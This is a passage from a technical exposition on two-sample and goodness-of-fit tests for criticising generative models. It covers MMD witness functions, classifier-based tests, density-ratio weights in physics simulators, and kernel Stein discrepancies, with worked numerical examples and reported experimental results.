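Each test ran on 100 fresh sets of samples, with 1,000 relabellings per test. At the 1% level, the kernel with learned weights rejected every time, with no p-value above 0.001. Power was 57% for the kernel with the optimised bandwidth and 42% for the median heuristic. The learned weights also showed that the images differed around the edges and along a vertical line through the centre.

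Sutherland and colleagues then evaluated the witness at each sample. It was highest on slanted strokes resembling "/" and lowest on vertical 1s, so the GAN slightly overproduced slanted strokes and produced too few upright 1s. To check whether the GAN simply drew too few 1s altogether, they ran a digit classifier on both sets of images and compared the counts of each digit with a chi-squared test. The p-values were uniform, as they should be when the proportions match.

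This explains why the annotators did so badly while the test succeeded every time. A slanted 1 is a realistic 1, and nobody can tell from a single image that there are too many of them. The result also shows that a small MMD can be strong evidence that the model and data differ. The MMD for this GAN was small, but it varied so little from sample to sample that the test could always detect the difference.

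### How the bandwidth changes the picture

The same samples can produce very different witness functions depending on the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is far smaller than the gaps between points, each of the m model samples produces a spike of height 1/m, and each of the n real points produces a pit of depth 1/n. With 1,000 model samples and 66 measurements, the pits are about 15 times as deep as the spikes are high, so the deepest troughs only mark where the measurements are. If the bandwidth is far larger than the whole data set, the witness is close to a straight line with slope (E x − E y)/σ². Its highest and lowest values then lie at the edges of the data, even if the model's worst error is in the middle.

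In the Blobs problem, if the model's blobs are round and the data's are stretched along a diagonal, the witness function with a bandwidth of 1 has, in each blob, a trough along that diagonal and a peak on either side. A bandwidth of 24 smooths out this pattern.

Subtracting two density estimates gives a critic a picture of where model and data differ. The link to the MMD adds a test of whether the two distributions differ and a way to choose the bandwidth for statistical power. A reviewer of Lloyd and Ghahramani's paper undersold this link, arguing that anyone looking for a model's errors would think of the subtraction and that the link is reassuring but has little practical use. The same reviewer called the choice of kernel the crucial issue, and that choice does matter. Lloyd and Ghahramani chose the bandwidth that estimated densities best, while Sutherland and colleagues chose the one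 that made the test most powerful, and these criteria can favor different bandwidths. A critic who sees a peak at one bandwidth should check how it changes at half and at twice that value.

### A peak has no p-value of its own

The MMD test compares whole distributions. When it rejects, the critic may conclude that the model is wrong somewhere, but not that any particular peak in the witness function is real, because even a witness function computed from a perfect model has a highest point.

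The height of a peak is also a poor guide to its importance because noise varies from place to place. Suppose a perfect model and the data both follow a standard normal distribution, with 200 points from each and a bandwidth of 0.3. Chance alone gives the witness a standard deviation of about 0.035 at 0 and about 0.005 at 3. A witness value of 0.03 is therefore unremarkable at 0, but at 3 it would take about six more model samples than real points, where we would expect about one of each.

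Ranking peaks by height therefore favours crowded regions, where a small relative error can outrank a large one elsewhere. For example, if two kinds of image are equally compact, producing a common kind 22% of the time instead of 20% contributes more to the witness than producing a rare kind 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. The error on the rare kind may matter more to the people using the model.

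Mhaskar, Cloninger and Cheng (2019), in *A witness function based construction of discriminative models using Hermite polynomials*, object that earlier work on comparing GANs used the raw size of the witness without a local baseline for judging whether a particular bump reflects structure or noise. They reshuffle the labels and recompute the witness to get a threshold for its value at a point. They also replace the Gaussian kernel with one that can take negative values, and report that the new kernel detects local differences more reliably.

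Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, compute a p-value at many chosen points. They estimate the probability that a point at x came from the first sample and compare it with the first sample's share of all the points. Reshuffling the sample labels shows how large a gap chance would produce at x, and a correction accounts for the number of points tested. They used seven measurements of shape to compare galaxies that form many stars with galaxies that form few, and mapped the regions where one kind was significantly more common. The method needs enough data near each tested point. *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions* (2020) notes that two distributions may differ only in a few small regions, which are particularly hard to find in many dimensions.

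A critic with plenty of data can confirm a peak more simply. She finds the peak with one part of the held-out data, writes down a rule for the region around it, and counts how many fresh points satisfy the rule. She needs fresh points because she chose the region for being unusual in the original ones. Suppose the peak suggests that a model draws too many slanted 1s. She defines "slanted" as leaning more than 20 degrees and finds 60 such digits among 1,000 new model samples and 30 among 1,000 unused real ones. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. If she follows up five peaks, she should test each at the 1% level to keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%.

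### Choosing test locations for power

Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, raise two objections to the witness function. Nobody can plot it in many dimensions, and its peaks are not necessarily where a test could best distinguish the distributions, because their height does not account for variance. The paper proposes searching directly for a few points, called test locations, that maximize a test's power.

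For a single location v and n points in each sample, the method pairs the samples and computes zᵢ = k(xᵢ, v) − k(yᵢ, v) for each pair. The average z̄ is exactly the witness function at v. The test statistic is

λ = n × z̄² / s²,

where s² is the variance of the zᵢ. It measures the witness at v in units of its own noise, which is the local baseline that raw height lacks. With several locations, z̄ becomes a list of witness values and s² a matrix that accounts for the correlations between them. This matrix discourages putting two locations in the same place. In an example with two normal distributions that differ in their means, once one location lies where the first distribution is denser, the best place for the second is where the other distribution is denser.

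The critic finds the locations and the bandwidth by gradient ascent on half the data, then computes λ on the other half. Under the null hypothesis, λ follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are locations, so she doesn't need a permutation test. Computation time grows only linearly with the number of points.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the method on papers from the NIPS conference, describing each paper by how often it used each of 2,000 words. With 394 papers in each test sample and a 1% significance level, the test using one optimised location distinguished Bayesian inference papers from neuroscience papers every time. The full MMD test did so 95% of the time, and a test using one random location did so 30% of the time. When they split Bayesian papers at random into two groups, the optimised test wrongly found a difference 1.2% of the time, close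 to the intended 1%.

A location is a list of 2,000 numbers, so the largest entries show which words matter most. Across 500 repetitions, the words that most often ranked in the top five were "spike", "markov", "cortex", "dropout", "recurr", "iii" and "gibb" (the last from Gibbs sampling, a Bayesian method). Most of these clearly belong to one of the two fields, though "iii" does not. In a second experiment, the method compared photographs of positive and negative facial expressions. The average location highlighted the nose, the upper lip and the lines beside the mouth.

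These features are easy to understand, but they came from comparing two kinds of real data with obvious differences. Jitkrittum and colleagues also combined results from 500 repetitions, whereas a critic usually has one split of her data and one set of locations. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (2018), which uses optimised locations to compare two models, adds that the locations may mean nothing if the test does not reject the null hypothesis.

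The method also has trouble with differences that repeat on a small scale. On Blobs, a few locations can cover only a few blobs. Jitkrittum and colleagues obtained much higher power with a variant that compares the two samples at chosen frequencies instead of points. But a frequency describes a pattern across the whole grid, so the critic learns less about where to look.

### Prototypes and criticisms

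The samples with the highest witness values often include many near-copies from a single peak. MMD-critic, from *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), offers a way round this. It summarises a large data set by examples. It first selects a few typical points, called prototypes, to minimise the MMD between them and the whole data set. It then selects "criticisms", points that the prototypes represent badly.

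The prototypes play the part of the model here. The method computes the witness function between the prototypes and the full data set, and chooses the set of criticisms C that maximises

Σ |f(x)| + log det K,

where the sum runs over the points in C and K is the matrix of similarities between them. The second term, the logarithm of the determinant of K, falls when two of the criticisms resemble each other, so it pushes the method to choose varied ones. A computer adds one point at a time, taking whichever helps most.

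On ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues describe the criticisms on handwritten digits as outliers. The witness hardly responds to isolated points, so these outliers were probably chosen because of the diversity term, which is largest for points that resemble none of the others in C.

In a pilot study, four people had to assign a new photograph to one of six groups of animals. They were right 87.5% of the time after seeing prototypes and criticisms, 75% after prototypes alone, 55% after the same number of random examples and 56% after all the images. Criticisms made them slower, taking them from 1.04 minutes per question with prototypes alone to 1.37. The gap between 87.5% and 75% is very uncertain because there were so few participants, a limitation Jitkrittum (2017) raised in slides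 about the paper.

A critic can apply the same selection to a generative model by replacing the prototypes with model samples. This would give a short, varied list of real points where the model's density is most wrong. The list has no p-values, so she still has to confirm anything she notices.

### Testing the witness on the other half of the data

When a critic learns a kernel on half her data and runs the MMD test on the other half, she throws away the witness from the first half and estimates a new one from the test points. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, keep the first one:

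1. Learn a witness function h on the training half of both samples.
2. Compute h once for every point in the test half.
3. Take the average of h over the model samples minus its average over the real points, and compare it with the same difference after reshuffling the computed values.

This is the same permutation test as for sentence lengths, with h in place of the number of words. The critic no longer has to guess the statistic, because h comes from the training half. The test is valid for any h, including the output of a neural network. It is also fast, since each relabelling only shuffles a list of numbers.

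The test is most powerful when the difference between h's two averages is large relative to its noise. If D is that difference and SE is its standard error on the test half, the power at the 5% level is approximately Φ(D/SE − 1.645). Kübler and colleagues therefore train h to maximise D/SE. For functions in a kernel's family, the best h has a closed form. It is the ordinary witness with less weight on the directions in which the points vary most, because those add the most noise.

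As before, splitting the data can reduce the test's power. On nine blobs with 100 points in each sample, tests that used all the data were more powerful than the witness tests when the researchers fixed a good bandwidth in advance. When they had to choose among ten bandwidths, keeping the training witness usually gave more power than estimating a new one. Keeping the training witness also improved the deep-kernel test of Liu and colleagues on particle-collision data.

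Wang and colleagues also train a witness to maximise signal relative to noise, so their flow-based test belongs to the same family. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026) measures a range of witnesses along the path by which a generator turns noise into data, and combines them into one statistic. On one synthetic and three image benchmarks, this statistic raised power by up to 33 percentage points over the strongest competitor with the same total number of samples.

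A learned witness h is useful for model criticism because the critic can examine the same function that the p-value refers to. She can sort the test samples by h and look at the highest and lowest. But a witness trained for power is no longer a difference between two density estimates, so a high value means that a point looks typical of the model's errors, not necessarily that the model produces too many points there. The p-value also applies only to the function as a whole. If a GAN's digits score higher on average than real ones, the critic has confirmed that h separates them, but "too many slanted strokes" is her interpretation of h, and she has to count the strokes in fresh samples to test it.

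## Trained classifiers and other learned critics

The most familiar way to learn a function that separates two samples is to train a classifier. The classifier is trained to predict whether a point is a model sample (labeled 0) or held-out data (labeled 1), and is then tested on unseen points to check whether it beats guessing. Jerome Friedman proposed this method in 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab worked out its properties and applied it to GANs in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016).

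Training a GAN already produces a classifier of this kind, called the discriminator. Lopez-Paz and Oquab advise against using it for criticism, because it may have overfitted to artefacts the generator produced during training. Criticism should instead use a new classifier, trained on data that neither the generator nor the discriminator has seen.

### Testing accuracy against chance

The test has five steps:

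1. Pool equal numbers of model samples and held-out points, and label them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Compute its accuracy, the share of test points that it labels correctly.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the model is perfect, the classifier has a 50% chance of labeling each test point correctly. With 1,000 test points, the number of correct labels has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 15.8. At the 5% level, the critic rejects the model if the classifier gets at least 527 right, an accuracy of 52.7%. The threshold is 59% with 100 test points and about 50.8% with 10,000.

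Using equal numbers of model samples and real points sets chance accuracy at 50%. With 10,000 model samples and 1,000 real points, a classifier that labels everything "model" is 91% accurate even though it hasn't learned to tell them apart.

Unlike an MMD value, accuracy also translates directly into a share of misplaced probability. If the model puts a share d of its probability in the wrong place, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + d/2, so a true accuracy of 55% means that at least 10% of the model's probability is misplaced.

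Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε and there are n test points, then at the 5% level

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²) ).

With 1,000 test points, the test has about 94% power if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, but only about 35% if it is 52%. Reaching 80% power at 52% accuracy would take about 3,900 test points. Training the classifier on more of the data can raise its accuracy but leaves fewer points for the test.

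In effect, the classifier searches all functions with values between −1 and 1, a family that was too large for the MMD. The classifier test can use this family because it measures the separation on new points, where a function that has only memorised its training points does no better than chance.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried a neural network classifier with a single hidden layer of 20 units on the conference papers that Jitkrittum and colleagues had used. In each of five comparisons between fields, the classifier test detected the difference in every trial, while the full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. When both samples came from the same field, the classifier test wrongly reported a difference 0.2% of the time at the 1% significance level.

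When Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested GANs on raw pixels, every test they ran separated real from generated images almost perfectly, whether or not the generated images looked convincing. A faint checkerboard pattern in the generated images was enough to identify them. The rejections were correct, but an accuracy near 100% for every GAN doesn't help in choosing between them, so Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared features from a pretrained network instead.

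### From a classifier's output to a density ratio

Most classifiers compute a probability before they assign a label. Suppose the critic has 1,000 model samples and 1,000 real points, and a small region contains 20 of the model samples and 60 of the real points. A well-trained classifier should give a point there a 60/80 = 0.75 probability of being real. The odds are 0.75/0.25 = 3, which means a real point is three times as likely as a model sample to fall in that region.

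This holds in general. Write p for the model's density, q for the data's density and C(x) for the output of an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers. Then

C(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and so w(x) = C(x) / (1 − C(x)) = q(x) / p(x).

The ratio w(x) is called a weight. If the numbers of model samples and real points differ, the weight is the odds that x is real, multiplied by the number of model samples divided by the number of real points. A weight far above 1 means the model produces too few samples near x, and a weight near 0 means it produces too many. The witness function also locates errors, but because it is model minus data, it is positive where the model produces too many samples.

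The functions differ because training maximises different things:

| Function | What it maximises | What it ideally gives at x |
|---|---|---|
| MMD witness | Difference in averages, among functions of size 1 or less in the kernel's family | A smoothed version of p(x) − q(x) |
| Classifier's label | Accuracy | Which of p(x) and q(x) is larger |
| Classifier's probability | Average log probability of the correct label | The ratio q(x)/p(x), after conversion to odds |

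Ranking errors by difference and by ratio can give opposite orders. In the earlier example, the witness ranked a common kind of image, produced 22% of the time instead of 20%, above a rare kind produced 1% of the time instead of 0.1%. Their weights are 0.91 and 0.1, so the classifier ranks the rare kind first. But the ratio is hardest to estimate where data are scarce. A thousand held-out images would contain about one of the rare kind, so a network's output for that kind depends largely on how it extrapolates from other images.

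### What thresholded accuracy throws away

Accuracy counts an output of 0.51 the same as an output of 0.99, so many near-guesses can hide strong evidence from a few confident predictions. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.49 or 0.51 on 980 of 1,000 test points and gets half of them right. On the other 20, it outputs 0.05 or 0.95 and gets 19 right. Its accuracy is 509/1,000, or 50.9%, with a p-value of about 0.3. Yet random guessing would get at least 19 of those 20 points right only about 0.002% of the time.

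Averaging the log odds takes into account how confident the classifier is about each point. The log odds are about ±2.94 for points given a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, but only ±0.04 for points given 0.51 or 0.49, so the confident points dominate the average. The critic gets a p-value by running the witness test of Kübler and colleagues with the negative log odds as the witness function h.

Using the log odds also has a theoretical justification. For two known distributions, the most powerful test at any level rejects when the likelihood ratio is large (the Neyman–Pearson lemma), and the log of that ratio is a sum of log density ratios over the points. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) builds its statistic from estimated classification probabilities to approximate this likelihood-ratio test. The optimality holds only to the extent that the classifier has learned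 the true ratio.

*Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* compares two versions of the classifier test, one based on log odds and the other on accuracy, using two ten-dimensional Gaussian mixtures that differ only in how two of the coordinates are correlated. With 1,000 training and 1,000 test points from each distribution, the log-odds test had a power of 46% and the accuracy test had a power of 30%.

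### Classifier weights in particle physics

Physicists use simulated collisions directly in their measurements, so an error in a fast generative simulator can cause an error in a published result. Diefenbacher and colleagues describe how to check such a simulator with classifier weights. The physicist trains a classifier on generated and reference events, computes the weight w(x) for each new event and plots a histogram of the weights. If the model is good, the weights form a narrow peak around 1. A long tail of large weights means the data contain structure the model underproduces, and heavy tails on both sides mean the model produces too much in some regions and too little in others. The physicist can then select the events with extreme weights and see where they lie.

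A modeler should plot the weights of real events as well as generated ones. Suppose 90% of the data lie in one cluster and 10% in another, and the model produces only the larger cluster. Every generated event then has a weight of about 0.9, so the model looks nearly perfect. Only the real events in the missing cluster have enormous weights.

The same approach works for a simulator that takes an input, such as one that generates a detector's response to a particle of given energy. If the generated and reference samples have the same distribution of energies, the density ratio for pairs of energy and response equals the density ratio for the response given the energy. The physicist therefore gives the classifier both the energy and the response.

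### A search for new particles turned on a generative model

Physicists developed a test called the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) to look for unexpected phenomena in collider data. *Learning to Validate Generative Models* (Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues, 2025) uses it to look for errors in generative models.

NPLM writes the density of the tested events as the reference density multiplied by exp(f(x)), so f is the log density ratio, here of generated to real. The function f is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, fitted as a classifier with a penalty on its size. With N_D tested events and N_R reference events, the statistic is

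t = 2 [ Σ f(x) over tested events − (N_D/N_R) Σ (exp(f(x)) − 1) over reference events ].

The first sum is the log-likelihood ratio. The second corrects for any failure of the fitted density to have a total probability of 1.

NPLM computes t on the same events it used to fit f, so it does not have to split the data. Overfitting then makes t large even when the two distributions are the same. In one four-dimensional experiment, t averaged about 98 when both samples came from the reference. NPLM therefore repeats the whole fit on many samples drawn from the reference to get the distribution of t under the null hypothesis. A fast solver for kernel methods makes the repeated fits practical.

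Cappelli and colleagues applied the test to FlowSim, a flow-based generator of jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions. Each jet has 16 measured properties. The reference sample contained 1 million jets from the conventional simulation, and they ran 40 tests at each of several sample sizes. They report each p-value as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a normal distribution's upper-tail probability equals the p-value. A Z-score of 3 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001.

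| Generated jets tested | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Z-score | 0.34 | 1.01 | 1.62 | 3.82 | 7.08 | 11.82 |

This test does not detect FlowSim's errors in 5,000 jets but easily detects them in 100,000. Cappelli and colleagues estimate by interpolation that the Z-score reaches 3 at about 40,000 jets and 5 at about 70,000. They suggest using such figures as an upper limit on how many events a physicist can generate before the model's errors become detectable. The limit is specific to the test, however, and a measurement that depends on one badly modelled property could be wrong with fewer events.

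The largest Z-scores also depend on extrapolation. The null distribution came from 200 simulated samples, which alone cannot give a p-value below 1/201, or a Z-score above about 2.6. For larger Z-scores, Cappelli and colleagues use a chi-squared curve fitted to the 200 values. They checked that the curve fits well but say they do not yet understand why. The evidence against FlowSim at 200,000 jets is overwhelming, but the Z-score of 11.82 is not precise.

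The jet experiment showed that the model was wrong but not where. Cappelli and colleagues located the misfit in a simpler setting, using flows trained on mixtures of three normal distributions. In four dimensions, a flow trained on 100,000 points had a median Z-score of 9.88, and one trained on 500,000 points had a median of 1.93. They plotted the 1% of generated points with the highest values of f. For the worse flow, these points lay in the tails, where it produced too many points and got the correlations wrong. For the better flow, they were spread more evenly, and Cappelli and colleagues attribute most of them to chance.

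The test was more sensitive when the true distribution was the reference and the generated points were the tested sample. With 40,000 tested points, the better flow had a Z-score of 5.93 in this setup and 4.05 with the roles reversed. This is probably because flows assign some probability to regions where real data never occur. Generated points in those regions stand out against real data, whereas real points are rarely unusual under a model that spreads its probability too widely.

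### Zero flow: the expected displacement between paired points

Flow-based generators learn a velocity for every position and use it to move points. The zero-flow test of Wang and colleagues learns velocities that move points between the model's distribution and the data's.

A model sample X and an independently drawn real point Y have displacement Y − X and midpoint (X + Y)/2. Swapping X and Y reverses the displacement but leaves the midpoint unchanged. If the two distributions are equal, the swapped pair is as likely as the original, so the displacements average to zero among all pairs with a given midpoint.

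When the distributions differ, the average displacement is non-zero at some midpoints. Suppose the model produces −1 or 1 with equal probability and the data are always 0. The means are equal, so the displacement averaged over all pairs is zero. But a pair with midpoint ½ must have X = 1 and Y = 0, so its displacement is −1, and a pair with midpoint −½ has a displacement of +1. At both midpoints, the average displacement points towards 0, where the model produces too few samples.

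A zero average at every midpoint implies equal distributions only under a technical condition that some simple distributions, such as the uniform, do not meet. Wang and colleagues therefore also use other points on the line between X and Y. For each pair, they choose a point at random, symmetrically about the midpoint, so the swapping argument still works. This version requires only that both distributions have finite means.

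The test then works as follows:

1. On the training half of both samples, train a network h that takes a position Z between the two points and outputs an arrow. It can either predict the displacement or maximise the average of the score below relative to its standard deviation.
2. On the test half, pair model samples with real points and compute the score h(Z) · (Y − X) for each pair. The score is positive when the arrow points roughly the same way as the displacement.
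3. Average the scores. For the p-value, flip the sign of each score at random, recompute the average and repeat many times.

Swapping X and Y reverses the sign of the score and, under the null hypothesis, changes nothing else, so flipping signs gives a valid test however badly h is trained. As in the witness test, power depends on the mean score relative to its standard deviation. If the mean is 0.1 standard deviations, the power at the 5% level is about 26% with 100 test pairs and 72% with 500.

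On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-10.1, the two ways of training h gave powers of 99.5% and 99.8%, while the classifier test had a power of 43% using log odds and 40% using accuracy. All of these tests split the data in half, so the classifiers' lower power was not due to having fewer images. The advantage of Wang and colleagues' method was smaller on images from current generators.

### Comparing two denoisers

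The path-based test replaces the single network with two denoisers, one trained only on model samples and the other only on real data. A denoiser estimates the original image from a noisy copy, as the network in a diffusion model does. For each held-out image, the test adds noise, has both networks restore the image, and subtracts one network's squared error from the other's. It computes this score without using the labels, averages it over many noise levels, and runs a permutation test on the averages.

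An ideal denoiser depends on the distribution of the images it restores. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* shows that if the ideal denoisers for two distributions agree at even one noise level, the distributions are equal. With a particular weighting of the noise levels, the expected value of the test statistic approaches the difference between the average log density ratios under the two distributions. The classifier test on log odds estimates the same difference, but the denoising networks are not trained to tell the samples apart.

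The four variants tested differ in what the networks predict and in how the test weights the noise levels. Each image experiment compared a sample from one class with a sample in which 10% of the images came from another class: 8s among handwritten 3s, right lungs among scans of left lungs, and ankle boots among sneakers. The Gaussian experiment is the one with two correlated coordinates. The table gives power at the 5% level. Each distribution had 1,000 training and 1,000 test points for the Gaussian mixtures, and 200 of each for the images.

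| Comparison | Four path-based variants | Strongest other test | Classifier, log odds | Classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 31–68% | 46% | 46% | 30% |
| Digits | 50–67% | 42% | 12% | 8% |
| Lung scans | 87–97% | 64% | 12% | 8% |
| Shoes | 71–98% | 96% | 12% | 9% |

The paper's reported gain of 33 percentage points comes from the lung scans, where even the weakest variant beat every other test. On the shoes, two of the four variants did much worse than the combined-kernel test MMDAgg. No variant was best on every problem, so comparing the best variant on each problem with the other tests overstates the method's performance.

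The score can also be used to locate errors. In a two-dimensional experiment with three clusters, the researchers replaced 10% of one sample with points from a different distribution and ranked that sample by score. When the replacements formed a new cluster, they made up about 89% of the top-ranked tenth, compared with the 10% expected from a random ranking. When they formed a stretched version of an existing cluster, they made up only 38%, because many of them overlapped with ordinary points. The ranking, like the peaks of a witness function, has no associated error rate.

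English and colleagues compare the two samples by interpolating between them. This requires no training, so all the data go into the test. They mix every model sample with every real point in a fixed proportion, say 80% to 20%, and add noise, then repeat this with the proportions reversed. If the model and data distributions are equal, the two sets of mixtures have the same distribution, which a permutation test can check.

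With 270 points per sample from the nine blobs, this test had 93% power, compared with about 76% for the combined-kernel tests and 34% for a random-forest classifier. On the earlier missing-digits problem, it had 77% power, compared with 62% for MMD-FUSE and 43% for the classifier. No one has yet tested the method thoroughly on larger images, and it takes many times as much computation as a kernel statistic.

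### When a classifier cannot separate the samples

In all these tests, a badly trained network causes missed errors, not false rejections. Diefenbacher and colleagues point this out for the AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen real point a higher output than a randomly chosen model sample. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier barely separates the two, either because the model is good or because the classifier failed to learn the difference.

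The experiments above show how serious this is with small samples. One digit image in ten was wrong, but the accuracy test rejected the model in only 8% of trials, barely above its 5% false rejection rate. Another test found the error in two thirds of trials with the same number of images.

Using a bigger network does not reliably help. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant improvement from more flexible classifiers in their experiments. For the path-based test, changing how the two networks shared their parameters raised one variant's power on the shoes from 74% to 92% but lowered it on the digits. This test also has no power if both denoisers settle on the same poor approximation, even when the distributions differ.

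Diefenbacher and colleagues suggest a partial check on the classifier, which is to weight each generated event by w(x) and compare the reweighted histograms of single variables with the real ones. If the generated jets are too light on average and the classifier has missed this, its weights are all close to 1, and the reweighted jets are still too light. Any visible disagreement shows that the classifier is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that it is reliable, because it may have missed an error in how the variables depend on one another.

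A critic can also test the classifier by planting an error of known size. She takes two sets of real images, replaces 5% of one set with images of another kind, and reruns the whole procedure several times, including the training, with the same sample sizes. Because no generative model is involved, she can use images from the generator's training set and save the held-out data. If the classifier misses the planted error in most runs, its failure to separate the model's samples from real images does not rule out an error of that size.

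## Stein discrepancies: testing data against the model's density

Kernel tests and classifiers use only a model's samples. Some generative models also have a formula for their density p(x), and a Stein discrepancy compares held-out data with that formula directly, without model samples. This helps most when sampling is slow or unreliable. For example, a two-sample test can reject a perfect restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) because the sampler stopped too early and produced poor samples.

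*A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016) and *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit* (Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton, 2016) independently introduced the test. Both start from an identity due to the statistician Charles Stein.

### Stein's identity

Often the model's formula gives the density only up to a constant. The density is then p(x) = r(x)/Z, where r(x) is easy to compute and Z is the normalising constant that makes the total probability 1. Computing Z requires adding up r over every possible x, which is infeasible for an image with 784 pixels.

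The test avoids Z by using the score, the gradient of the log density. In one dimension,

s_p(x) = d/dx log p(x) = d/dx log r(x) − d/dx log Z.

Z does not depend on x, so the last term is zero. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, the score is μ − x, which points towards the mean from either side.

Stein's identity says that if x comes from the model, then

E[ s_p(x) f(x) + f′(x) ] = 0

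for any smooth function f such that p(x)f(x) vanishes at both ends of the line. The proof is integration by parts:

1. The score equals p′(x)/p(x), so the average of s_p(x)f(x) under the model is ∫ p′(x) f(x) dx.
2. Adding the average of f′(x) gives ∫ [p′(x) f(x) + p(x) f′(x)] dx. By the product rule, the integrand is the derivative of p(x)f(x).
3. The integral is therefore p(x)f(x) at +∞ minus p(x)f(x) at −∞, which is zero.

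For a standard normal model, f(x) = 1 gives E[−x] = 0, so the mean is 0, and f(x) = x gives E[1 − x²] = 0, so the variance is 1. Every other choice of f gives another property that data from the model must have. The MMD test estimates a function's average under the model from samples, but here we know the average is exactly zero.

If the data have a different density q, the average is usually not zero. Subtracting Stein's identity for q leaves

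E[ s_p(x) f(x) + f′(x) ] = E[ (s_p(x) − s_q(x)) f(x) ],

where x is now a real data point. The test therefore measures the difference between the two scores, although the critic never has to compute the data's score.

### The kernel Stein discrepancy

As with the MMD, the critic searches a kernel's family for the function of size 1 or less that gives the largest average. That maximum is the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD). Its square is KSD² = E h(x, x′), where x and x′ are independent data points and

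h(x, x′) = s_p(x)·s_p(x′) k(x, x′) + s_p(x)·∇ₓ′k(x, x′) + s_p(x′)·∇ₓk(x, x′) + Σ ∂²k(x, x′)/∂xᵢ∂x′ᵢ.

The sum runs over the dimensions of the data. Liu, Lee and Jordan point out that this discrepancy is the MMD with h as its kernel. By Stein's identity, h averages to zero whenever one of its points comes from the model, so only the data-with-data term remains.

Suppose the data are standard normal and the model is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 1. Their scores are −x and 0.5 − x, which differ by 0.5 everywhere, so KSD² = 0.5² × E k(x, x′). With a Gaussian kernel and σ = 1, this is 0.25 × 0.577, or about 0.14. With 100 data points, the estimate that averages h over all pairs, including each point with itself, has an expected value of about 0.165, compared with about 0.02 if the model were correct.

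A permutation test cannot supply the threshold, because there is only one sample and so no labels to shuffle. Chwialkowski and colleagues use a method called the wild bootstrap:

1. Compute h for every pair of data points and average the table.
2. Give each point a random sign, +1 or −1, multiply each entry by the signs of its two points, and average again. Repeat this many times.
3. The p-value is the share of these signed averages that are at least as large as the original.

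Random signs hardly change how the average varies if the model is right, but they cancel the entries' positive mean if it is wrong. The p-value is accurate only for large samples. When successive observations are correlated, as in a time series, independent signs make the threshold too low, so the method changes the sign only occasionally along the series.

The model must also be fixed without using the test data. *Composite goodness-of-fit test with the Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Brück, Reimoser and Baier, 2025) shows that fitting parameters to the test data adds a term to the statistic's distribution, and derives a bootstrap that accounts for it.

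Liu, Lee and Jordan tried the test with 100 data points on RBMs with 50 visible and 10 hidden units, which are small enough to sample exactly. Only a likelihood-ratio test that used both distributions did better. The MMD test's performance depended on the number of exact model samples, and with approximate samples it failed to distinguish correct models from wrong ones.

The advantage is smaller when sampling is easy. Chwialkowski and colleagues repeated Lloyd and Ghahramani's check of a smooth-curve model of solar data, using 41 held-out points. The Stein test gave an average p-value of about 0.1 without using any simulated data sets. The MMD test gave about the same average but needed 10,000 simulated data sets.

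### Finding where the model fits worst

The function that attains the KSD is the Stein witness. Up to its size, it is

g(v) = E[ s_p(x) k(x, v) + ∇ₓk(x, v) ] = E[ (s_p(x) − s_q(x)) k(x, v) ].

Unlike the MMD witness, g(v) is a vector that points towards regions where the model's density is too high relative to the data. In the shifted-normal example, it points right everywhere because the model's mean is too high.

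*A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Jitkrittum, Xu and colleagues, 2017) evaluates the arrows at a few test locations and averages their squared lengths. The computation grows in proportion to the number of data points, while the full KSD compares every pair. With a Gaussian kernel, unless the witness is zero everywhere, it is nonzero at almost every location, so in theory one random location is enough. In practice, the method optimises the locations and bandwidth on part of the data, as in the two-sample version.

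They fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the coordinates of 5,500 robberies in Chicago in 2016 and tested them on another 5,500. For a mixture of two normals, the best location for showing the misfit was in the tails of the data. A mixture of ten fit somewhat better there, but the test still rejected it. The data have a sharp edge that follows the city's geography, which normal distributions fit poorly because they fade out gradually.

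In another experiment, the researchers changed just one of an RBM's 2,000 connection weights. Two-sample tests failed to detect the change even with large samples, because they used only samples from the model. The optimised Stein test and the full KSD both gained power as the sample grew. The full KSD was somewhat more powerful for large samples but took far longer to run.

### Why the test misses wrong proportions

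Suppose half the data lie in a cluster centred on −6 and half in a cluster centred on 6, each normal with a standard deviation of 1. The model has the same two clusters but puts 10% of its probability on the left cluster and 90% on the right one. The Stein test almost never detects this difference, even though 40% of the probability is in the wrong cluster.

The score of a mixture is an average of the clusters' scores, weighted by the probability that x came from each. A point at −3 almost certainly came from the left cluster under either set of proportions, so the model's score and the data's score are both −6 − (−3) = −3, to more than ten decimal places. They differ substantially only near 0, where the model's score is 4.8 and the data's is 0. Only about 3 data points in 10 million fall within 1 unit of 0.

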